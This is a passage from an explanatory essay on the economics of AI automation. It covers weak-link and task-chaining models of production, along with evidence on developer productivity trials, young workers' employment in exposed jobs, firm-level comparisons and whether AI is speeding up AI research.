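The last row rests on assumptions that favor AI, since much of the 57% needs added software and GDPval's assignments come with tidy briefs that most work lacks. But its result isn't out of line with other economists' estimates. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Aghion and Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over ten years. Acemoglu's figure comes to less than 0.1 points a year.

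The theorem is accurate only for small changes. It also leaves out any effect that one task has on another, which the next models cover.

### One bad step can spoil the product

In 1986 a faulty rubber seal, an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after it in 1993. In Kremer's theory the qualities of the steps multiply, so one bad step can ruin the whole product. If a job has ten steps and each goes right 95% of the time, independently of the others, everything goes right

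$$0.95^{10}\approx 60\%$$

of the time. If an employer then hands one step to an AI that gets it right 80% of the time, the figure drops to about 50%, however fast the AI is.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's time to this. A worker divides $h$ hours among $n$ tasks, and the quality of each is the worker's productivity $a$ multiplied by the hours spent on it. Output is the product of the qualities, $(ah/n)^n$. If machines take over $m$ of the tasks and do them with quality $\theta$, the worker can spend all $h$ hours on the rest, and output becomes

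$$\theta^{m}\left(\frac{ah}{n-m}\right)^{n-m}.$$

If a worker splits ten hours evenly across ten tasks and $a$ equals 1, each task has a quality of 1 and total output is 1. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality, the worker has 11% more time for each of the other nine, and output rises to $(10/9)^9\approx 2.6$. Output would rise even if the machine's quality were only 40% of the worker's. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism, and it can raise workers' pay because their remaining tasks now limit the value of everything else.

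A gain of 160% from freeing a tenth of someone's day is hard to believe. It assumes that twice the time gives twice the quality, but a lawyer's second reading of a lease rarely finds as much as the first. If quality rose only with the tenth root of time, the gain would be about 10%, and the machine would have to be at least 91% as good as the worker to be worth using. The direction of the effect seems right for jobs where care matters, but its size is uncertain.

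Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another in this way, exposure indexes overstate how many workers AI will displace. Murugan and colleagues, who built such an index, acknowledge that averaging over tasks may wrongly treat them as if they added up.

Which tasks remain also affects who can do the job. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of an accounting clerk whose software takes over routine bookkeeping. The clerk still has to handle exceptions and difficult clients, so fewer people qualify, and wages may rise while employment falls. If software took over the hardest part of a job, more people could do the rest, and wages could fall while employment rises. Measuring the share of a job's tasks exposed to AI doesn't show which of these cases applies.

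### Chains of tasks

The order of the tasks also matters. A data scientist might define a business question, find the data, analyze them, draft a report and present it. If AI does the middle three steps in one go, the data scientist has to check only the report. If AI does only the second and fourth, the data scientist has to check two things and pass work back and forth more often.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, turn this into a formula. Let $t_i$ be the time a person needs to prompt AI and check its work on step $i$, and $q_i$ the chance that AI gets the step right. The person repeats the attempt until it succeeds. For an unbroken chain of AI steps from $\ell$ to $r$, with a check only at the end, the expected human time is

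$$\frac{t_r}{q_\ell\,q_{\ell+1}\cdots q_r}.$$

A longer chain fails more often but saves the checks in between. In one of the paper's examples, a job has two steps that are easy for AI and two that are hard. (The paper gives no units, so call them minutes.)

| Step | By hand | One AI attempt, with checking | AI's success rate | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for AI | 8 | 6 | 70% | 8.6 |
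| Hard for AI | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |

Neither kind of step is worth giving to AI on its own. If the order is easy, hard, easy, hard, chaining steps together doesn't help either, so the person does everything by hand in 28 minutes. But if the two easy steps come first, AI can do both with a single check, which takes $6/(0.7\times0.7)\approx 12.2$ minutes instead of 16 and reduces the total to 24.2 minutes. An exposure score would be the same for both orders.

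It can make sense to give AI a step it does badly if that step is part of a chain. In another of the paper's examples, AI succeeds at the middle of three steps only 30% of the time. The three steps take 35.4 minutes if the better option is chosen for each one separately, but 15.6 minutes if AI does all three and starts again after every failure.

These savings depend on the model's assumptions that checking the end of a chain takes no longer than checking its last step alone, and that the person always notices a failure. In the four-step example, the saving disappears if checking two steps' work takes 7.8 minutes instead of 6. An early fault can also carry through to a report that looks fine, as happened in GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment at Epoch. Demirer and colleagues say that their mechanism would still work if each extra step added a little checking time, as long as this was less than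 the time the step would take on its own.

They also looked for chains in real work by combining O\*NET's tasks with records of what people use Claude for. When they put each occupation's tasks in order, runs of neighboring AI tasks averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than chance would produce. A task was also about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to appear in the Claude records if the task next to it did, after allowing for differences between occupations or between kinds of task. GPT-5-mini supplied the order, since O\*NET doesn't record it, but the clustering also appeared in business processes whose order practitioners had written down. This evidence fits the model but doesn't prove it, because the usage records pool many people's conversations, and two neighboring tasks may both appear in them even if nobody gave AI both at once.

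Over a longer period, firms can also change which tasks each job includes. In the same model, a worker's pay reflects every skill the job requires, so it is cheaper to split a job between two specialists unless handing over the work takes too long. For example, professors wipe their own boards because finding someone to do it for less would interrupt the lecture. AI makes it cheaper to keep a broad job whole, because the worker needs fewer skills, but it may also make handovers quicker. The model therefore doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

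### Weak links in a whole economy

Jones and Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the economy. In their model, all tasks are essential to some degree, and a parameter $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one can make up for less of another. When $\sigma$ is below 1, even an infinite amount of one task leaves total output finite. Suppose AI does tasks that now account for a share $s$ of GDP, and does them with unlimited productivity, while everything else stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

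$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}.$$

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. If $\sigma$ is one half, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of $\sigma$ is 0.3, which gives less than 1%. They also consider cognitive work, which they take to be half of all labor and therefore a third of GDP. The first two rows of the table are their cases, and the others apply the same formula to larger shares:

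| Share of GDP that AI does without limit | Output if $\sigma=0.3$ | Output if $\sigma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

A fifth more output is a surprisingly small gain from infinite productivity at all cognitive work. It is this small partly because the calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If AI freed up half of all labor, many of those people could move to the tasks that AI can't do, and output would rise further. *GATE* (2025), another model of AI automation, includes both extremes. By default, its workers move freely to the remaining tasks. In the alternative, they stay where they are, which makes the bottlenecks as severe as possible. Reality is presumably somewhere in between,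 since a lawyer can become an electrician, but retraining takes time.

The weak links also grow in importance as the rest of the economy improves, which economists call the Baumol effect. An economy might spend $50 on documents and $50 on nursing. If documents become ten times cheaper but people want only twice as many, it will spend $10 on documents and still $50 on nursing. Documents fall from half of all spending to a sixth, so the next tenfold improvement in AI's writing will matter much less than the first.

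To support their model, Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses' productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 came mostly from automating more tasks. By their estimate, if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of that growth would have been lost, even with existing machines still improving. But their figures for how fast businesses automated came from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic." When they halved those figures, the minimum amount by which machines' yearly productivity growth exceeded people's fell from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. This sensitivity affects their forecasts but not the logic of weak links.

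### Why slow effects now don't predict slow effects later

In the table above, the step from 33% to 90% matters less than the step from 90% to 100%. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only when machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. By the same reasoning, small gains today do not rule out enormous ones later. An economy in which AI did 90% of everything might be less than three times as rich as ours but close to an explosion in growth.

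Something similar can happen in a single job. Gans reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Whether everyone keeps a job depends on demand. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, describes a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten and customers want no more than before, the firm will fire nine of them, but if lower prices attract enough new customers, it will hire more workers.

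Take a firm with 100 workers whose only cost is labor, which passes on every saving to its customers, and suppose that AI costs nothing. The elasticity of demand measures how strongly sales respond to the price:

| Share of the work AI does | Workers if sales never change | Workers if elasticity is 1 | Workers if elasticity is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 141 |
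| 90% | 10 | 100 | 316 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an elasticity of 1 or more, no one could tell from the employment figures that the job was about to disappear. The assumptions are extreme, since few markets can grow a hundredfold, but they show why steady employment is poor evidence that a job is safe.

Employers' incentives could make the change even more sudden. Imas supposes that automating a task costs $10 million. If 19 other tasks remain, the firm still needs the worker, but if it's the last task, the firm saves the whole wage. A reader commenting on the essay concluded that workers with many interdependent tasks may become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value. Imas worries more about truck drivers, whose job consists largely of one task, than about management consultants, although exposure scores rank consultants as more exposed.

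Chains have thresholds too. Demirer and colleagues work through a job with one easy and one hard step, in which AI gets better at both as its general quality improves:

| AI's success rate on the easy step | On the hard step | Fastest arrangement | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | About 0% | Both steps by hand | 14.0 |
| 80% | 9% | AI does the easy step | 11.0 |
| 90% | 31% | AI does the easy step | 10.4 |
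| 95% | 57% | AI does both, with one check | 7.4 |
| 100% | 100% | AI does both, with one check | 4.0 |

Going from 80% to 90% on the easy step saves about half a minute, and going from 90% to 100% saves more than six minutes. Across the economy the jumps would be less visible, because different jobs would reach their thresholds in different years. AI may also never reach some thresholds. Jones and Tonetti mention helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten class as tasks that people seem likely to do for decades. If such tasks are 5% of the economy and stay that way, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them.

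The disagreement about growth is therefore mostly about when the last tasks will be automated. When Jones and Tonetti extend the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If they instead assume that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, and that machines eventually take over every task, the model breaks down, with income becoming infinite around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones, because it expects automation to come sooner.

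Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, gives two reasons for this, both based on how the model is built. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, but in practice companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back, because that would be most profitable. The model also has no separate category for AI systems that do a worker's job, and their numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. Both objections seem right, though Coey admits that suggesting extensions to the model is much easier than building them.

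Cunningham argues in *Taking AGI Literally* that if AGI means a system that can do every task a person can, including physical ones, then any task that only people can do shows that AGI hasn't arrived. Bottlenecks would then affect when AGI arrives, not what it would do. Slow adoption wouldn't limit its effect much either. Suppose potential output doubles every year, but actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap each year. After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level, and closing 3.5% of the gap adds more than the whole original economy in a single year. This is a sound reply to anyone who expects true AGI to change little, but it doesn't apply to the uneven systems of 2026, which do face bottlenecks.

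Explosive growth may not require automating every task. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), the share of tasks that people do can shrink more and more slowly and never quite reach zero, yet growth still explodes once investment in machines can respond, while wages stagnate.

### Could a few tasks be enough?

All the formulas above weight each task by its current share of time or costs. That undervalues research, whose results change how people do everything else. Suppose research costs 3% of GDP. Under the weak-link formula with $\sigma$ at one half, automating it perfectly would raise output by about 3%. But if research now makes the economy 1% more productive each year, and AI doubles that to 2%, the economy will be 22% more productive after 20 years than it would otherwise have been, and the gap will keep growing.

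AI research is the most important case because automating part of it could produce better AI, which could then do more of the research. Todd thinks AI might automate AI research before it can do most other jobs, and that fully general AI could follow soon after. In early 2026 he put the chance of automated AI research before 2029 at about 25%. He made that forecast before Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than recruited experts, and before OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. If he is right, strong AI for a small set of tasks could be transformative in Karnofsky's sense while still failing at much ordinary office work. Coey notes that Jones and Tonetti's model can't represent this feedback between AI and AI research, since it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas.

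Research also has weak links. Even if AI did a project's coding and analysis instantly, the project might still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips, or for someone to decide what to test. As Jones puts it, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Even so, a lasting doubling of the pace of AI research would be a very large effect for such a small part of the economy, and AI could produce it without being able to do unrelated jobs such as running a kindergarten.

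Jones adds that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up the dangers, because production needs every link to hold, while breaking one can be enough to do great damage. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would add little to GDP by his formula, but someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

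## Has AI measurably changed productivity and employment?

AI can make one task much faster without changing the whole job much. Its effects should therefore be easiest to find in studies that time people on particular tasks, harder in hiring, and hardest in national statistics.

### Timing people with and without AI

The best-known early study followed 5,179 customer support agents while their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. The economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond compared agents who had the assistant with agents who were still waiting for it. Those who had it resolved about 14% more issues per hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that new and less-skilled agents gained the most, while the most experienced gained little or nothing. The study came out in 2023, so the assistant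 was no better than that year's models.

One explanation is that the assistant passed on the best agents' habits to everyone else. That would leave the best agents with little to learn, and it fits Dell'Acqua's experiment, in which the weaker consultants improved most. But the gain doesn't extend to all customer service. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, found that AI improved agents' conversations with customers without helping them resolve more problems, and that it disrupted the work of top performers. The agents in the earlier study handled long, technical questions from businesses, where good suggestions may help more.

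Software developers have taken part in several randomized trials, with very different results:

| Trial | AI tools from | People | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Summer 2024 | 96 engineers | About 21% less |
| METR, first trial | February–June 2025 | 16 developers | 19% more (range 2% to 39% more) |
| METR, follow-up, returning developers | Late 2025 | 10 developers | 18% less (range 38% less to 9% more) |
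| METR, follow-up, new developers | Late 2025 | 47 developers | 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more) |

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave Google engineers a complex task like those they do at work, and they warn that the range around their 21% estimate is wide. METR's study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), instead had developers work on their own projects, which they had known for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. AI slowed them down, possibly because someone who already knows the code has less to gain from an assistant that doesn't.

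The developers didn't notice the slowdown. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. That would mean they worked 1.25 times as fast as without AI, but they actually worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

### Developers who won't work without AI

By late 2025 many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and the results of METR's follow-up looked better for AI. But both ranges include zero, and METR (2026) considers the trial unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Hours were hard to count because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

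One developer admitted to withholding tasks from the trial that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out a single task like that can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9.5 with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 87.5, or about 20%. If the developer withholds the last task, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

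METR therefore thinks the true gains were probably larger than the measured ones. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the same data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers' expectations were partly right, so the withheld tasks probably would have raised the average. Still, 12% is far less than many developers say they gain, which suggests some caution about the size of the true gains.

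In METR's survey of May 2026, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI. If participants overestimated their speedup as much as the developers in the 2025 trial did, they were really working about twice as fast. Participants also estimated how much more valuable AI had made their work, and the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times (METR, 2026). Speed and value can differ because people use AI for extra tasks they wouldn't have bothered to do by hand. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

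Evidence about newer agents is mostly observational. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that about 500 contributors made to OpenAI's Codex software between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, the estimated time for a single contributor's changes exceeded 24 hours. No one could do that much work in a day unaided, although some of the changes may have taken more than a day to prepare. The estimates also depend on AI's judgment, and there was no comparison group to show how much the same people would have done without agents.

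### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

If AI lets experienced staff do more, employers may hire fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this effect in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month through June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by GPT-4's exposure scores from 2023 and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

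Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have employed 110 young people for every 100 in 2022, but they employed 89. Since

$$\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx 0.81,$$

their employment was 19% below where it would have been. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Workers over 30 showed no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample grew by about 6%.

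A gap this large in one age group hardly affects the total. The two most exposed groups employed 57% of the workers aged 22 to 25, who are less than a tenth of the sample. A shortfall of 21 jobs for every 100 in 2022 therefore comes to

$$0.10\times0.57\times0.21\approx 1.2\%$$

of all employment at most.

Employers mostly created the gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and base pay changed little. The gap was larger in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude than in those where they work on tasks with it. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners, though occupation figures drawn from chat logs are unreliable.

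### Allowing for interest rates, remote work and education

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and technology companies were reversing their hiring boom from the pandemic at about the same time. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen got similar results when they left out computer occupations, and again when they left out technology firms. They also allowed for other differences between occupations. For this they used firms with records back to 2018, and compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth:

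| Differences allowed for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Sensitivity to interest rates makes almost no difference. But the measure comes from rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that make goods, so it may not capture how higher rates affected office work in 2022.

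Allowing for education halves the gap. With all three allowances, the range runs from about −19 to +3 points, so the remaining gap could be due to chance. Allowing for education may remove part of AI's effect, because AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. It may also remove the effect of other problems graduates faced, such as pandemic school closures when the 22-to-25-year-olds of 2026 were about 16 to 19. Education is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because young people also lost ground in exposed occupations that employ few graduates.

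The ADP sample may also exaggerate the gap. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in ADP's records but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and chance could explain the smaller figure. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the mismatch is mainly in education, health care and public administration. They say they have not shown that AI is the cause. The 19% figure is a well-documented pattern in one large payroll sample, but it is not an estimate of how many jobs AI has taken.

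### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that job prospects in exposed occupations were already worsening when ChatGPT came out. They used monthly claims for unemployment benefits to estimate the chance that a worker in each broad occupational group was out of work and claiming. This risk is usually lower in exposed occupations, such as programming, than in less exposed ones, such as construction, but the gap began to shrink in early 2022. After ChatGPT's release, the risk in the most exposed occupations leveled off instead of rising faster.

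Frank and colleagues also tested whether the advantage shrank in step with interest rates. When they left interest rates out of the analysis, exposed occupations seemed to do much worse after ChatGPT's release. Once they included interest rates, adding a separate effect of exposure after the release explained less than 0.1 percentage points more of the variation, and that effect was not statistically significant. A researcher who attributes every change after November 2022 to AI could therefore mistake the effect of higher interest rates for the effect of AI.

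However, people who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment benefits. If employers respond to AI by not hiring graduates, the claims won't show it, and the payroll records suggest that hiring has fallen. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT was released. These graduates also got fewer of the better-paid jobs, which suggests that the market for new graduates had weakened more generally.

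The two groups of researchers disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that employment in exposed occupations was falling relative to less exposed ones before ChatGPT. In their data, young workers' employment in exposed occupations had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones by mid-2020, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, up to late 2022, only reversed the pandemic boom, but the other 17 came later and still need an explanation.

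Interest rates alone don't explain those 17 points well, because the gap kept growing after rates peaked and began to fall. AI is one possible cause, but there are others. Remote work, for instance, may make it harder to train beginners, and it continued after the pandemic. Frank and colleagues also cite research from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that job postings for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations fell at similar rates. This is evidence against the idea that AI is replacing beginners first.

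### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

Exposure scores only estimate where AI could be useful. A more direct test compares employers that adopted AI with similar employers that didn't. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) does this for Denmark by linking a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, including law, accounting and software development.

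Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters:

$$\text{effect}=(A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}})-(N_{\text{after}}-N_{\text{before}}).$$

The method cancels out anything that affects adopters and non-adopters equally. For example, if rising interest rates cut hiring by 6% at both, the estimated effect of AI is zero.

Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that chatbots' effects on workers' earnings and hours were close to zero two years after ChatGPT's release, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots every day. Denmark also had a decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't contribute more to it than others. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline.

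However, workers reported that their tasks had changed. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with AI initiatives had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output, and 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other work. That would explain how AI could save time without changing recorded hours.

The Danish comparison isn't perfect. About 40% of workers had used chatbots even where the employer did nothing to promote them, so it partly compares more AI use with less. It would also miss jobs lost at firms that don't use AI but compete with firms that do. The records end in December 2024, when the best models could handle only much shorter tasks than the agents of 2026, so the result is evidence about chatbots but not about agents.

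American evidence on employment is mixed. Frank and colleagues describe a study in which junior employment fell from 2023 at firms that advertised jobs for generative AI specialists, relative to firms that didn't. But firms that hire such specialists may differ from others in many ways. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) compares occupations whose exposure to AI rose quickly with others that have similar workforces. Over three years, it finds no significant difference in employment or unemployment. The same method finds no differences in a period that ended before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that the occupations were comparable to begin with.

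### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. The figure compares about 31.9 million actual jobs with the 33.4 million there would have been if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers mostly hired fewer people rather than dismissing workers.

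The number of missing jobs depends heavily on the year the trend starts. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, had earlier counted about twice as many by extending the trend from 2015 to 2019. Growth was steady in those years, while the period from 2005 also includes the financial crisis, so its trend is lower. The two counts may also define white-collar work differently.

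The researchers name AI, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes of the change, but extending a trend can't separate the three. Their comparison by industry is a little more informative. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the economy as a whole barely changed. But these industries could also have done more of the extra hiring during the pandemic.

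The report's subtitle, "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers" (Burning Glass Institute, *All Research*), claims more than its findings show. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US has AI companies among its partners, including Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. It isn't obvious which way this would bias the results, since those companies benefit if AI looks powerful but not if people blame it for unemployment.

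### Productivity, revenue and investment

Employment in the main white-collar sectors, which produce more than 40% of US GDP, fell by 1.9% between November 2022 and early 2026 while their output grew, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). Their output per worker therefore rose, whatever the reason. Levanon argues that these sectors have become the main driver of a surge in productivity across the economy.

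Even if output had stayed the same, losing 1.9% of workers would have raised output per worker by about 1.9%. Output grew, so the gain was larger. But output per worker can also rise because firms buy more equipment, or because they hired too many people in 2021 and could manage without them. A surge that began around November 2022 is also early to attribute to AI, since few companies had reorganized their work around chatbots by 2023.

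AI companies' revenue shows more directly that people find the technology useful. Anthropic's annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from about $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in spring 2026. That is still only about 0.03% of the world's annual output of roughly $111 trillion. Revenue is an imperfect measure of AI's effect, because a customer may gain far more than it pays, or may be paying for an experiment that it later abandons. High revenue also doesn't require general ability, since a tool that only wrote software could earn a great deal.

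Data center construction is already a large economic effect of AI. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, will spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and other projects. This spending reflects what investors expect AI to do later, but it counts toward GDP now, even if they turn out to be wrong.

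### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI companies have the best models and the strongest reasons to use them, so a speed-up might appear first in their own research. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that it had found no significant speed-up of its AI research as a whole. The Russian news site iXBT reports in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) that AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but agents handled only 11.9% of code changes entirely by themselves in September, up from 7.5% in April. People were still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

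Google DeepMind based its report on a survey of 12 senior staff and an index of its models' scores on 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards. This 30% increase in the monthly rate was not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with either no speed-up or a substantial one. The newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more investment and computing power.

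Six weeks later Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited the company's faster progress to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop its successors. The company's own report is better evidence, because Kavukcuoglu gave no measurements and Google was trying to catch up with its rivals at the time. He may, however, have been thinking of newer models than the report covered.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research, and it shortened its forecasts mainly for that reason. This estimate contrasts with Google DeepMind's finding, but the two don't have to conflict, since laboratories may differ. Nobody has run a randomized trial of AI's effect on a whole laboratory, and one would be hard to run because few researchers would agree to work without AI for months.

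### What economists expect

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, called for urgent preparation for AI's economic effects. In *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), they warn that AI could bring a larger transformation than the Industrial Revolution in much less time. AI that did this would meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI.

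Their statement shows what experts think might happen, not what AI has already done. It also doesn't show that the signatories agree on a forecast. Daron Acemoglu, who had estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years, supported the call because he wants AI to develop in ways that benefit workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped organize the statement, published the finding of no widespread job displacement a month later, which doesn't contradict expecting a large effect in the future.

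### Which expected effects have appeared?

If transformative AI were partly here, it should already be making some workers faster, changing whom employers hire, and speeding up some research. If it were fully here, productivity should be growing several times as fast as usual.

| Expected effect | State of the evidence | Data run to |
|---|---|---|
| People finish some tasks faster | Seen, but the size is unknown for current models | Late 2025 for trials |
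| Employers hire fewer young people for exposed jobs | Seen in US payrolls; AI's role is disputed | June 2026 |
| Exposed workers of all ages lose their jobs | Absent | June 2026 |
| Pay changes in exposed jobs | Mostly absent | June 2026 |
| Firms that adopt AI employ fewer people | Absent in Denmark; disputed in the US | December 2024 in Denmark |
| White-collar firms produce more with fewer people | Seen; AI's role is disputed | Early 2026 |
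| AI speeds up AI research | Disputed | November 2026 |
| Productivity grows at three to five times its historical rate | No evidence | Early 2026 |

The last column matters because AI is improving faster than researchers can collect and analyze data. None of the developers in the trials used a model from late 2026, so the trials can't rule out much larger gains today. The payroll records are more recent and include the first half of 2026, when agents could already complete long software tasks. They still show no general loss of employment among experienced workers in exposed occupations. Employers may need more time to respond. Repeating the Danish comparison with 2026 records could help test this by showing whether firms that gave their staff agents now hire differently from firms that didn't.
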